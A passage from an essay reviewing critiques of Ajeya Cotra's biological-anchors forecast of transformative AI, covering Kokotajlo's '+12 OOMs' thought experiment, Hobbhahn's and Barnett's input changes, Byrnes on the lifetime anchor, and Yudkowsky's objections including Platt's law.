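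Shah also admitted that the basis for comparing brains with computers was weak. Cotra's method assumes that, at any given time, human designs fall short of natural ones by roughly the same factor in different fields. Christiano had compared several human designs with natural ones and found that the human versions were typically 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. Shah wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that support for the rule was "very small and fragile" and came from a single eight-page document. He could not tell from the document exactly which measures the rule was meant to cover, or why one should compare the sizes of a brain and a network rather than the compute each uses to learn.

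Shah suggested looking at more examples and checking whether the gap was equally constant in 1950 or 2000. He also sketched why the rule might be true. If evolution and human engineers are both far from the best possible designs, the gap between them may depend mostly on how much searching each has done, and so be similar in every field. He did not fault Open Philanthropy for leaving this work undone, because he thought its researchers' time was better spent on Davidson's later report.

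Another commenter questioned whether a weak argument deserves much influence just because the alternatives are weaker. Even the clearest model available may be so unlikely to be right that it should hardly change anyone's forecast. Shah replied that he gave Cotra's framework a medium chance of being a good way to think about the subject, and that someone who starts with almost no idea can learn a lot from a poor argument. He still thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt the resulting distribution directly, although he had come close to doing so himself in 2020.

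Yudkowsky thought it was better to say "I don't know" than to give a wrong answer. That only partly helped a foundation deciding how to spend its money, since doing nothing about TAI also implies a view of when it will come. Karnofsky wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. If so, the foundation needed only rough bounds, and a 15-year error in the median did less damage than it would have done to a plan built around 2050.

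The alternatives to the report have a mixed record. According to one participant in the discussion, superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was far more accurate. In the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, however, Toby Ord described an exercise he had run in 2017, mostly with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each participant drew a curve showing when they expected human-level AI. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034.

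That is closer to what most forecasters now expect than 2050 is, so at least one group seems to have done better with unaided judgment. But forecasts from eight people who disagreed by up to 55 years are weak evidence, and Ord published their dates only after they had come to look good. The comparison also depends on what is being forecast. In the same discussion, Barnett said that about 2050 was still a reasonable median for TAI as Cotra had defined it, with economic growth becoming ten times faster. His own median was around 2045.

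The defense is stronger if "least bad" means easiest for others to correct. When algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed, people could see which numbers to replace, which they couldn't have done with a curve drawn from intuition. Astral Codex Ten reports that putting measured growth rates into Davidson's extended version of her model moves its estimate to 2030.

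## The case for keeping the method and moving the dates earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but he thought its dates were much too late. In a review posted under her announcement of the report, he said that when people asked for his views on timelines, he first asked whether they had read it. If they hadn't, he explained the framework and told them that all discussion of timelines should begin there. If they had, he explained why he thought TAI would take much less computation than Cotra estimated, and why the requirement might fall faster than she projected.

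Kokotajlo compared the framework to the models climate scientists use, and its rivals to extending a line through past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He therefore objected to treating Cotra's result as one estimate among several. He thought someone who got one date from her model and another from trends in economic growth should start with her model, extend it to cover what they think it omits, and adjust for whatever is left, instead of averaging the two dates.

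He also thought that the model assumed very little. A reader who believes that data is the bottleneck can still use it by raising the starting requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. But because the model can fit almost any view, it does little to show which view is right. When Kokotajlo used it, he replaced the six anchors with his own distribution for the computation required, which was only partly influenced by them. His case for an early date therefore depends on how he chose that distribution.

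### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo defended his choice in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which he posted on LessWrong in March 2021. He had spent months changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that most of his disagreements hardly affected the date. For example, if the price of computation kept falling at its faster historical rate, her median would only move to about 2045. The date depended most on how much computation it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020, so he dropped his other objections and wrote about that one.

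He asked readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer becomes a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. A project that used 1e23 FLOP in reality, such as AlphaStar, would get 1e35. Readers first consider what developers could build, then estimate the chance that any of it would be TAI by the end of 2020. This is the same as the chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough for TAI with 2020 methods, so a reader can put the answer into Cotra's model.

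Kokotajlo described five projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to the size of a human brain. (The original had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.) Developers train it on all 30,000 games in the online store Steam, which he estimated would take about a tenth of the budget. They use the rest on predicting text and video and on conversations with billions of people.
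- Amp(GPT-7) starts as a language model with 1e17 parameters. Many copies work together like the staff of a large office, splitting up tasks and combining the results. Developers run 50,000 of these offices, keep the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights is a rerun of evolution in a simulated world. Cotra put evolution's computation at 1e41 FLOP, so developers would have to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding creatures for solving puzzles.
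- Skunkworks is automated engineering. Software spends a million times more computation on simulating designs than existing tools do, and tests 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations. NASA had already flown antennas found by a search of this kind. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency in tests, compared with 38% for the conventional pair.
- Neuromorph is a rough simulation of a scanned human brain, with plausible random details where the scan falls short. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 1e25 FLOP, so developers could try 100,000 versions in each of 100,000 generations.

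Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce TAI. His own reasoning suggested 99%, but he lowered the figure to allow for unknowns and for other people's judgment. Cotra's answer was about 50%, since 1e35 FLOP is roughly the median of her distribution. (He worked this out by measuring her graph with a ruler.)

To show the effect on the forecast, he took a reader who answers 80% and otherwise agrees with Cotra. Every probability below 1e35 FLOP then rises in the same proportion:

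new probability = old probability × (0.8 / 0.5)

The adjustment raises a 30% chance of transformative AI to 48%. Cotra's model reached 30% a little after 2040, so the adjusted median falls at roughly that date, about ten years earlier than hers.

Raising the answer from 80% to 99% moves the median only about two years earlier. If we draw a straight line between Cotra's 18% for 2036 and 47% for 2050, an answer of 80% gives a median of about 2042, 90% gives 2041, and 99% gives 2040. Someone nearly certain that 1e35 FLOP is enough could still doubt that 1e29 is. Kokotajlo considered the calculation conservative because it makes the probability drop abruptly at 1e35, while a smoother curve would put more of the probability at lower amounts of compute. But the five projects are all designed to use the whole budget, so they give little guidance on how much lower those amounts should be.

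Kokotajlo's exchange with Joe Carlsmith shows why the smaller increases matter. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough, not far below Kokotajlo's answer, but only a 25% chance for a millionfold increase. Kokotajlo was confident that TAI would arrive by 2030 if a millionfold increase was enough. Cotra's trends nearly imply this. Under them, a developer in 2030 can afford 9e27 FLOP, and better algorithms make that equivalent to about ten times as much compute in 2020, which is close to a million times AlphaStar's total. Kokotajlo later guessed that Carlsmith's two answers implied a median of a ten-billionfold increase. When he entered that in Davidson's extended version of the model, it gave a 50% chance by 2033.

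### Objections to the five projects

In a poll attached to the post, everyone agreed with Kokotajlo, which surprised him. He later found several people whose answers were below 80% and listed ways the projects might fail. One was that language models might stop improving predictably as they grow. He gave this about a 20% chance of happening within the next millionfold increase in computation.

Rohin Shah asked why nobody had managed to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, if Neuromorph was likely to work. By Kokotajlo's per-neuron figure, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3e17 FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron separately, while humans have far too many neurons for that. Shah replied that even if a worm were 100 times harder to simulate, it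 would cost only $300. Neither knew the research on worms well enough to settle this, and Kokotajlo already considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed.

Another reader, who worked in aerospace, doubted that Skunkworks would get far on computation alone. Engineers lack good experimental data on problems such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and a faster computer would not supply it. Kokotajlo largely agreed.

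A third reader found errors in the arithmetic for Amp(GPT-7). Kokotajlo had used six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), but running a model takes about two. He had also counted each call to the model as one token. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, the plan needs 5e37 FLOP, 500 times the budget. The developers could run fewer generations, but it is hard to say what they would lose. A reviewer on LessWrong complained that nobody knew what abilities a hundred million calls would produce.

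Kokotajlo conceded that he had described how developers would train these systems without arguing in detail that the results would be transformative. He left that argument out partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for advanced AI. He makes a good case that anyone who answers 50% should explain what would go wrong in all five projects, but he gives much less support for the 90% figure.

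### Changing the inputs one at a time

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reran Cotra's code with inputs he found more plausible. He kept the anchors and tried to change as little else as possible. He produced a best guess, an aggressive version, and a personal estimate that also allowed for things outside the model, such as wars and pandemics.

| Input or result | Cotra | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal |
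|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
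| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Applying Hobbhahn's best-guess changes to a single anchor gives a rough idea of which ones matter. On Cotra's inputs, the median training requirement for her medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2043. Assuming that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation, instead of ten times as much, moves the date to 2035. In her formula, a smaller model needs less computation to run and fewer training examples, so making it 30 times smaller makes training about 500 times cheaper. Hobbhahn's faster rate of algorithmic progress then brings the date forward to 2033, and his slower fall in prices pushes it back to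 2034.

If Hobbhahn kept Cotra's caps, faster algorithmic progress alone would not change the 2043 date. Cotra capped the improvement for this anchor at a thousandfold, and the requirement would have reached that limit by 2043 at either rate. Faster progress would lead to an earlier date only if TAI arrived before the limit was reached, or if algorithms could improve more than she allowed.

This anchor's estimate therefore depends mostly on his assumption about the brain, which is hard to test. Cotra argued that human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. A model that needs less computation than the brain would have to be an exception or do without much of what the brain does.

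Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for two of its most important trends. Cotra used a distribution for the amount of computation required, but assumed that the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms each improved at a set rate. Hobbhahn would have preferred distributions that changed over time, but the code did not allow for this, so he used his judgment to widen his personal estimate afterward.

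In December 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he now favored timelines even shorter than his aggressive forecast, and gave his median as 2030 or earlier. In another update he applied that median to artificial general intelligence. He was unsure about TAI because he had conflicting views on how powerful AI would affect the economy.

### Uncertain trends can also mean later dates

Matthew Barnett had made the criticism about fixed values about nine months before Hobbhahn, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, but he concluded that the dates should be later as well as less certain. The price of computation had halved only about every three and a half years over the previous decade. Cotra expected it to fall faster because the longer historical trend was faster and because a new Nvidia chip was much better than its predecessor. Barnett thought both reasons were weak, especially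 the second. He gave about a 20% chance that prices would start falling faster within 20 years and keep doing so for another 30.

One of his readers pointed to the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, so if the trend continued, by about 2080 one factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Someone else replied that factories had become far more productive, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady, and that manufacturers might build smaller factories when money ran out. The first reader answered that smaller factories would produce much less for each dollar.

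Another reader told Barnett that his point about uncertainty should make him take early dates more seriously, because a wider distribution has more probability at both ends. For example, the medium-horizon anchor's median becomes affordable in 2043 if prices halve every two and a half years, in 2038 if they halve every year and a half, and in 2051 if they halve every three and a half years. Allowing for all three rates makes an early date more likely, but it stretches the forecast further toward late dates than toward early ones.

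This reader also suspected that Barnett was using the wrong prices. Specialized chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic could make the price of large AI training runs fall faster than the price of general computing for the next few years, perhaps ten. Barnett's data would then be a poor guide to the years that matter most for short timelines. His criticism does more damage to mid-century forecasts, which depend on prices continuing to fall after those savings run out.

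Before 2020, Barnett thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind much. He and Hobbhahn found the same flaw in the model but drew different conclusions from it because they disagreed about the trends.

### A cheaper route through the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes, who studies how researchers might build AI that works like a brain, disagreed with how Cotra treated her lowest anchor. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), he wanted to show what would follow if four assumptions were true: human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, the algorithm is very different from today's neural networks, people could understand it although nobody does yet, and somebody will eventually work it out. He did not fully believe these assumptions himself.

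Cotra gave this anchor only 5% because existing systems need far more data than it allows, and because somebody should already have succeeded at such a low cost. Byrnes replied that neither reason applies to an algorithm that hasn't been discovered yet, because it might not follow the scaling rules of neural networks and nobody could have run it already.

Byrnes also rejected Cotra's thousandfold increase to the brain's lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP, since an algorithm that learned like a brain would presumably need about as many examples as a brain. He thought her argument that human designs are less efficient than natural ones counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations. On existing hardware, 1e15 FLOP per second would already draw about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Another factor of 1,000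 for the inferiority of human designs would raise the power draw to 200 megawatts.

Byrnes expected the true adjustment to be well below one. A circuit of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm that a programmer could replace with one line of code for a sine wave. Simulating every neuron would be like multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator. If he was right, training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. He also thought it plausible that developers would get from understanding the algorithm to TAI in less than ten years. By "plausible" he meant a probability above about 25%.

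A commenter objected that the argument depended heavily on its four assumptions, and that Byrnes also needed the discovery to come before other routes succeeded. Byrnes accepted that his conclusion was only conditional. That conditionality also makes it hard to turn his argument into a larger weight for the lifetime anchor, as Hobbhahn's 10% might seem to do. In Cotra's model, a requirement of 1e24 FLOP is affordable almost immediately, whereas the date in Byrnes's scenario depends on when somebody has the right idea, which the price of computation does very little to predict.

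A forecaster could instead treat discovering the algorithm as a separate route to TAI. If Cotra's model gives a 30% chance of TAI by some year, and there is an independent 10% chance that researchers will have found and developed the algorithm by then, the combined chance is 37%. This moves the dates earlier, but the size of the shift depends on the algorithm's probability, which neither Cotra nor Byrnes had a model for.

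### Whether the date came before the inputs

All these critics could change Cotra's date by changing her numbers, and in December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this was the method's flaw. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone asked him whether he valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, given that Kokotajlo saw it as building on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, adjusting each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030.

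Yudkowsky replied that if the method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo thought that experimenting with the model had instead changed his intuitions. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and that his own intuitions still played a central role. The model helped him express, refine and sometimes change them.

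His past forecasts are consistent with this account but don't prove it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts his median at about 2050 in early 2020 and at 2030 by that November, two months after Cotra released the report. The first date is inferred from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The second was his date for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turned out. But in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, from August 2020, he already described his timelines as shorter than most. He argued that if another five orders of magnitude of computation were enough for TAI, it would probably arrive within about five years. Unless he had seen a private draft, at least some of his reasoning came before Cotra's model.

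Hobbhahn's personal estimate gives Yudkowsky's suspicion some direct support, because Hobbhahn chose its inputs to fit a result. He adjusted the anchor weights to reflect considerations that the model left out, and told readers to ignore the weights and look at the final distribution. His other two forecasts are less open to this criticism, since he collected his disagreements before he knew how they would change the date and said he would have published a later one if they had produced it.

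*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky on the method. It argues that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to discard the biology and supply his own estimate of the computation required, which had always been the hard part. A commenter in the December discussion defended the model by comparing it to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. The comparison helps Yudkowsky at least as much as it helps Cotra, because a correct formula still leaves the answer unknown if its inputs are unknown. Drake's own inputs gave anything from 1,000 to 100 million civilizations.

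Still, 2030 and 2050 were not equally easy to defend. To get 2030 from Cotra's growth rates, Kokotajlo would have needed a median requirement of about 1e29 FLOP, a million times below hers. But at the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten reports, developers would reach about 2e33 FLOP in 2020 terms by 2030, only 50 times below her median. Kokotajlo expected prices, algorithms and spending all to improve somewhat faster than Cotra did, and people could check those expectations within a few years, though not his 90% figure. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against the estimate of how much computation TAI requires, but much weaker against the growth trends.

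Kokotajlo has since moved toward inputs he can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues base part of their forecast of when AI will fully automate coding on how much it already speeds up coding. They combine this method with two others, and each forecaster still weights the three by judgment.

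## The case against any estimate drawn from biology

Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Barnett all thought the report was worth correcting, but Yudkowsky thought people should discard it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued that no estimate of a quantity taken from brains or evolution, however careful, can be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary conversation of about 20,000 words in which he argues with a series of forecasters, ending with a character called OpenPhil who defends the report. Another character, Humbali, keeps telling him to be less confident. Yudkowsky wrote everyone's lines, so OpenPhil's positions are his guesses at what Cotra and her colleagues would say.

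### The earlier forecasts

The first forecaster is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that a whole brain does about 1e13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and, by Yudkowsky's account, therefore expected strong AI, meaning AI as capable as a person, around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

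In 2001 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2e16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006 someone on the internet estimated that every brain in evolutionary history had together performed roughly 1e43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also included his own failed forecast from 1999, that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

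On this account, each new forecaster believed they had fixed the last one's mistake. The 2006 calculation replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra replaced evolution with the training of a neural network. Yudkowsky thought they all shared a deeper mistake. He argued that AI's arrival date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the other two. Moravec predicted the first almost exactly, but that did not make his AI forecast accurate.

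Several commenters thought this was unfair to Moravec. Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would have its large effects between those dates. Another commenter found that the book says "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

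Karnofsky went further in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought that even 2010 to 2020 was an impressive forecast for 1988, when most people gave the subject no thought. He added that it should impress Yudkowsky more than it impressed him, since Yudkowsky expected AI sooner. The later date looks even better, because in 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the range of serious forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Moravec may have been lucky, since he left training out of his estimate altogether, but his forecast is a poor example to use in arguing that the method never works.

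Christiano also objected that nobody can call a forecasting method a failure without comparing it with other methods in use at the time. Oliver Habryka replied that a critic can show a method is bad without having a better one. Habryka's point holds for Yudkowsky's arguments about the reasoning behind these forecasts, but Yudkowsky's subtitle is a claim about their track record, and he needed the comparison to support it.

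### Computation and electricity

The essay's best-known argument is an analogy with energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how they use it. If nobody knows how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, there is no reason to expect the two amounts to be close.

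He was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so when a person recognizes a face, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row and must do the rest in parallel. A computer that does a billion steps in a row can imitate a slow machine with many parts, but such a machine cannot generally imitate the computer. Some tasks that take the brain a great many operations should therefore take few on a chip. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require.

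Jacob Cannell disputed that last figure. He pointed out that cells copy DNA using close to the minimum possible energy, and that the usual minimum applies only to computations that are infinitely slow or no more reliable than a coin flip. Another commenter replied that he was missing the point, because the question was how many operations the brain needs, not how much energy it uses for them. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky himself had offered the energy figure as evidence that the brain is inefficient in general. Cannell later wrote a long post defending the brain's efficiency. Gietelink Oldenziel called its claims radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

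The argument about steps in a row does not depend on the energy figure, so it holds even if Cannell was right about energy. But it shows only what a designer could do in principle. Karnofsky took Yudkowsky to be predicting software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, and said he would not bet on that for AI built in the coming decades.

Karnofsky replied to the electricity argument that a forecast based on power use would interest him if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if machines were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption, if AI had started to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought the equivalent conditions roughly held for computation.

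This is a good reply to the claim that the comparison means nothing, since people can observe that more computation makes AI better without knowing how a brain works. It is weaker evidence of how much computation is enough. Of the facts Karnofsky listed, only the one about insects links an amount of computation to a level of ability, and that comparison is loose. Cotra had judged a StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee. Scott Alexander, in his 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten, wrote that he had no idea what this meant, and asked whether the two were being compared at playing online games or at stinging people.

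### Natural and artificial designs

Alexander was more impressed by Christiano's table comparing human designs with natural ones. He reprinted it on Astral Codex Ten and named it as one of the two things that influenced him most. Cotra had used the table when she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation.

He had doubts about it too, because the estimates of nature's advantage span five orders of magnitude and may soon change. A few decades ago solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than plants at capturing sunlight, and a few decades from now they may be better. Still, he thought the table made the subject "feel less mystical". Nature usually outperforms human technology by a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster can widen the error bars to account for that.

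Those wide error bars do not make the forecast useless. On Cotra's trends, a tenfold change in the computation required moves the date by a little under three years, so a change of five orders of magnitude moves it by about 14 years.

The table is a weaker answer to the electricity argument than it looks, because much of it concerns energy. The typical gap of 100 to 1,000 times, applied to a 20-watt brain, implies that human-level AI will need between 2,000 and 20,000 watts. Even if that is correct, it doesn't help date its arrival, because an electric kettle uses about 2,000 watts and AI developers were never short of electricity on that scale. Defending a forecast based on computation requires showing that computation is what holds AI back. Karnofsky's evidence, unlike the table, bears on that question.

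### New ways of building AI

Alexander invented a Victorian scientist to show how a forecast of this kind might go wrong. In 1858 the scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the Moon does so, and takes it to be 350 kilometers across (Alexander allowed him a tenfold error). The longest ship is about 200 meters, and ships double in length every 18 years. They will be as big as the Moon after 10.8 doublings, so he predicts that the first spaceship will fly in 2052, the same year as the median in Cotra's model. Alexander admitted that he had adjusted the numbers to make the dates match.

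Yudkowsky thought that AI forecasters kept measuring the wrong thing, and he used the history of the field to support this. When Moravec was writing, programmers who wanted a computer to play chess wrote a program that searched through possible moves. Hardly anyone used much computation for training. In 2007 the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings combined 107 separate models, because nobody had a reliable way to use that much computation to make one better model. Training a single enormous network became the standard approach only later.

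Moravec therefore had no way to know that training would one day take most of the computation. Yudkowsky expected that Cotra was missing something equally important. The first human-level AI might be only partly a neural network, or not one at all, in which case her estimates of parameters and training examples would describe properties it does not have.

Cotra had allowed for better methods by assuming that the computation required would halve every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky applied a similar rate to the past:

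- A developer using only the methods of 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation.
- A developer using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with 8 to 16 times the computation.
- Anything that AI could do in 2021 should have been possible with 2006 methods and about 50 times the computation.

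He found this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, and extra computation would not have solved that problem.

Cotra replied in the comments that she had defined the requirement differently. For any given year, she imagined a large team of good researchers who could spend as much money as they liked and had two to five years to produce the program. They could invent new methods along the way, so a team that started in 2006 would not have been limited to what people knew then. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she was not sure of the exact ratios.

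Her definition deals with Yudkowsky's examples as he stated them, but it makes the model much harder to test, because nobody can measure what an imaginary team would have invented. Yudkowsky had suspected that people who fit such a model to the past use their knowledge of what happened, and readers cannot rule that out from her reply.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, defended the emphasis on computation in the most upvoted comment. He wrote that the computation used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few, and that much of the progress in software came from people adapting it to better hardware. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether he really believed that an old-fashioned search program could match AlphaGo given a reasonable amount of extra computation.

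Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computation helps. Beyond that range the gains shrink, and researchers need a new method to keep making progress. If they usually find one soon after they have the computation to use it, progress will follow computation fairly smoothly even though the methods keep changing.

Christiano drew evidence from chess, comparing the program that won the world computer championship in 1995 with a much later one. A team with the later software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computation, while later hardware would have let it win for less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure hardware mattered more. But software mattered far more for playing as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old programs basically could not get that good on any amount of hardware. Transformative AI is also a level that nobody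 had reached with existing methods, so the second measure seems closer to Cotra's problem.

Shulman persuaded Alexander. Another major influence on him was the idea that once enough computation is available, somebody will find a method that uses it. That would also explain why the analogy to the Victorian scientist fails: more computation lets AI researchers run more experiments and find better methods, whereas building longer ships did not bring anyone closer to a rocket.

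Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was too sure a new approach would take over by 2040. Deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a contender for most of the field's history. If approaches changed more often before 2012, that was probably because none worked very well. Astral Codex Ten found that the change Yudkowsky described had not happened by 2026.

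So a smooth trend can survive changes of method, and according to Xu, those changes keep it going. Kosoy noted that this gives some support to using a brain's computation as an upper limit, but none to the three anchors that Cotra weighted most heavily as a group. Those anchors assume that a network trained by current methods will perform like a brain once it is as big as one, and the methods might stop improving before that point. Xu agreed that estimating the original requirement was the main difficulty, and that the estimate might go wrong in the same way as a forecast based on watts.

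### Why he expected the dates to be too late

Even if biology can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, that is no reason to expect it before 2050. Yudkowsky's separate argument for an earlier date started from the fact that knowledge about AI accumulates. People rarely forget efficient methods, and developers are always looking for more efficient ones. An estimate based on the best method known today will therefore tend to be too high.

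He suggested that anyone who insisted on using biology should imagine a scale. At the top is the computation evolution used to produce brains, about 1e43 operations, which someone who knew nothing about designing a mind might need. At the bottom is the computation of a single brain. The discovery of modern training methods had already moved the estimate about ten orders of magnitude down the scale, and he expected later discoveries to move it further. On Cotra's trends, a new method that cut the requirement a thousandfold would make her date about eight years earlier.

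The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's essay objected that Yudkowsky had also said a brain-sized version of GPT probably would not reach human-level intelligence, and that its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3. If so, Cotra's figure is not an upper limit, and the true requirement could just as well be higher. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". He maintained that biology tells us very little about when human-level AI will arrive, and said that he expected it before 2050 because of his own understanding of AI, which he did not set out in the essay.

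This concession matters because the failed forecasts he had described suggest the opposite. Moravec had expected AI too early, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten. If readers had concluded from the essay's examples that such forecasts err in a consistent direction, they would have moved Cotra's date later.

Yudkowsky had one argument for early dates that did not depend on biology. He argued that if human-level AI arrives soon, it will be because current methods needed less computation than Cotra thought. If it does not arrive soon, researchers will have decades to find better methods, so it will still arrive before her date. In 2026 Alexander called this reasoning "basically on the mark" and judged that the first possibility was coming true. The argument leaves out a third possibility, that current methods stall and nobody finds a replacement for a very long time. That was hard to exclude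 in 2021, and Cotra partly allowed for it by giving a 10% probability to the case where none of her anchors is enough.

Humbali argues for later dates. He says that Yudkowsky's probabilities are concentrated in fewer years than Open Philanthropy's, so Yudkowsky is claiming to know more. To the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, Humbali says, he should spread his probabilities out and accept a later median. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic the humblest forecast would have a median 50,000 years away. That forecast does not sound humble, because it gives about a 99% chance that nobody will build human-level AI in the next thousand years.

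Commenters identified the flaw in Humbali's argument. Someone who loses confidence in an argument should return to what they believed before they heard it, and that need not be a wider or later distribution. Moving some of the probability in Cotra's forecast from around 2050 to the years just ahead would also easily make it both earlier and less certain. None of the replies tried to defend Humbali's argument, and Yudkowsky was careful to say that Open Philanthropy had never made it.

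### Platt's law

When the OpenPhil character gives its median as 2050, Yudkowsky answers with Platt's law, the claim that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after it is made. He named the law after Charles Platt, whom the writer Vernor Vinge cited in a 1993 speech. If the law is true, Cotra's median reflects what sounds reasonable to forecasters and would have been thirty years away whenever she wrote.

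Platt's actual remark seems to have been looser. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, then mentioned Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To avoid a date that keeps moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The famous forecasts, including most of those in Yudkowsky's essay, do not fit a thirty-year rule very well. The two oldest forecasts in the table below come from KQED, a public broadcaster.

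| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | By 1985 | Up to 20 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010, or 2028 on the other reading | 22 or 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil (brain-level computer for $1,000) | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |

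Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law on a larger set of forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts. At first he thought it held up well for something half meant as a joke. Karnofsky doubted it, so Barnett fitted a line to the data, and the line predicted that a report written in 2020 would give a date more than thirty years away. When he dropped all forecasts of dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the data fit the law better. The median forecast was 25 years ahead. Alexander thought a weaker version might be true, in which the expected date gets later by about a year every year. That seemed right to him for the period since 1960, but not obviously right since 1980.

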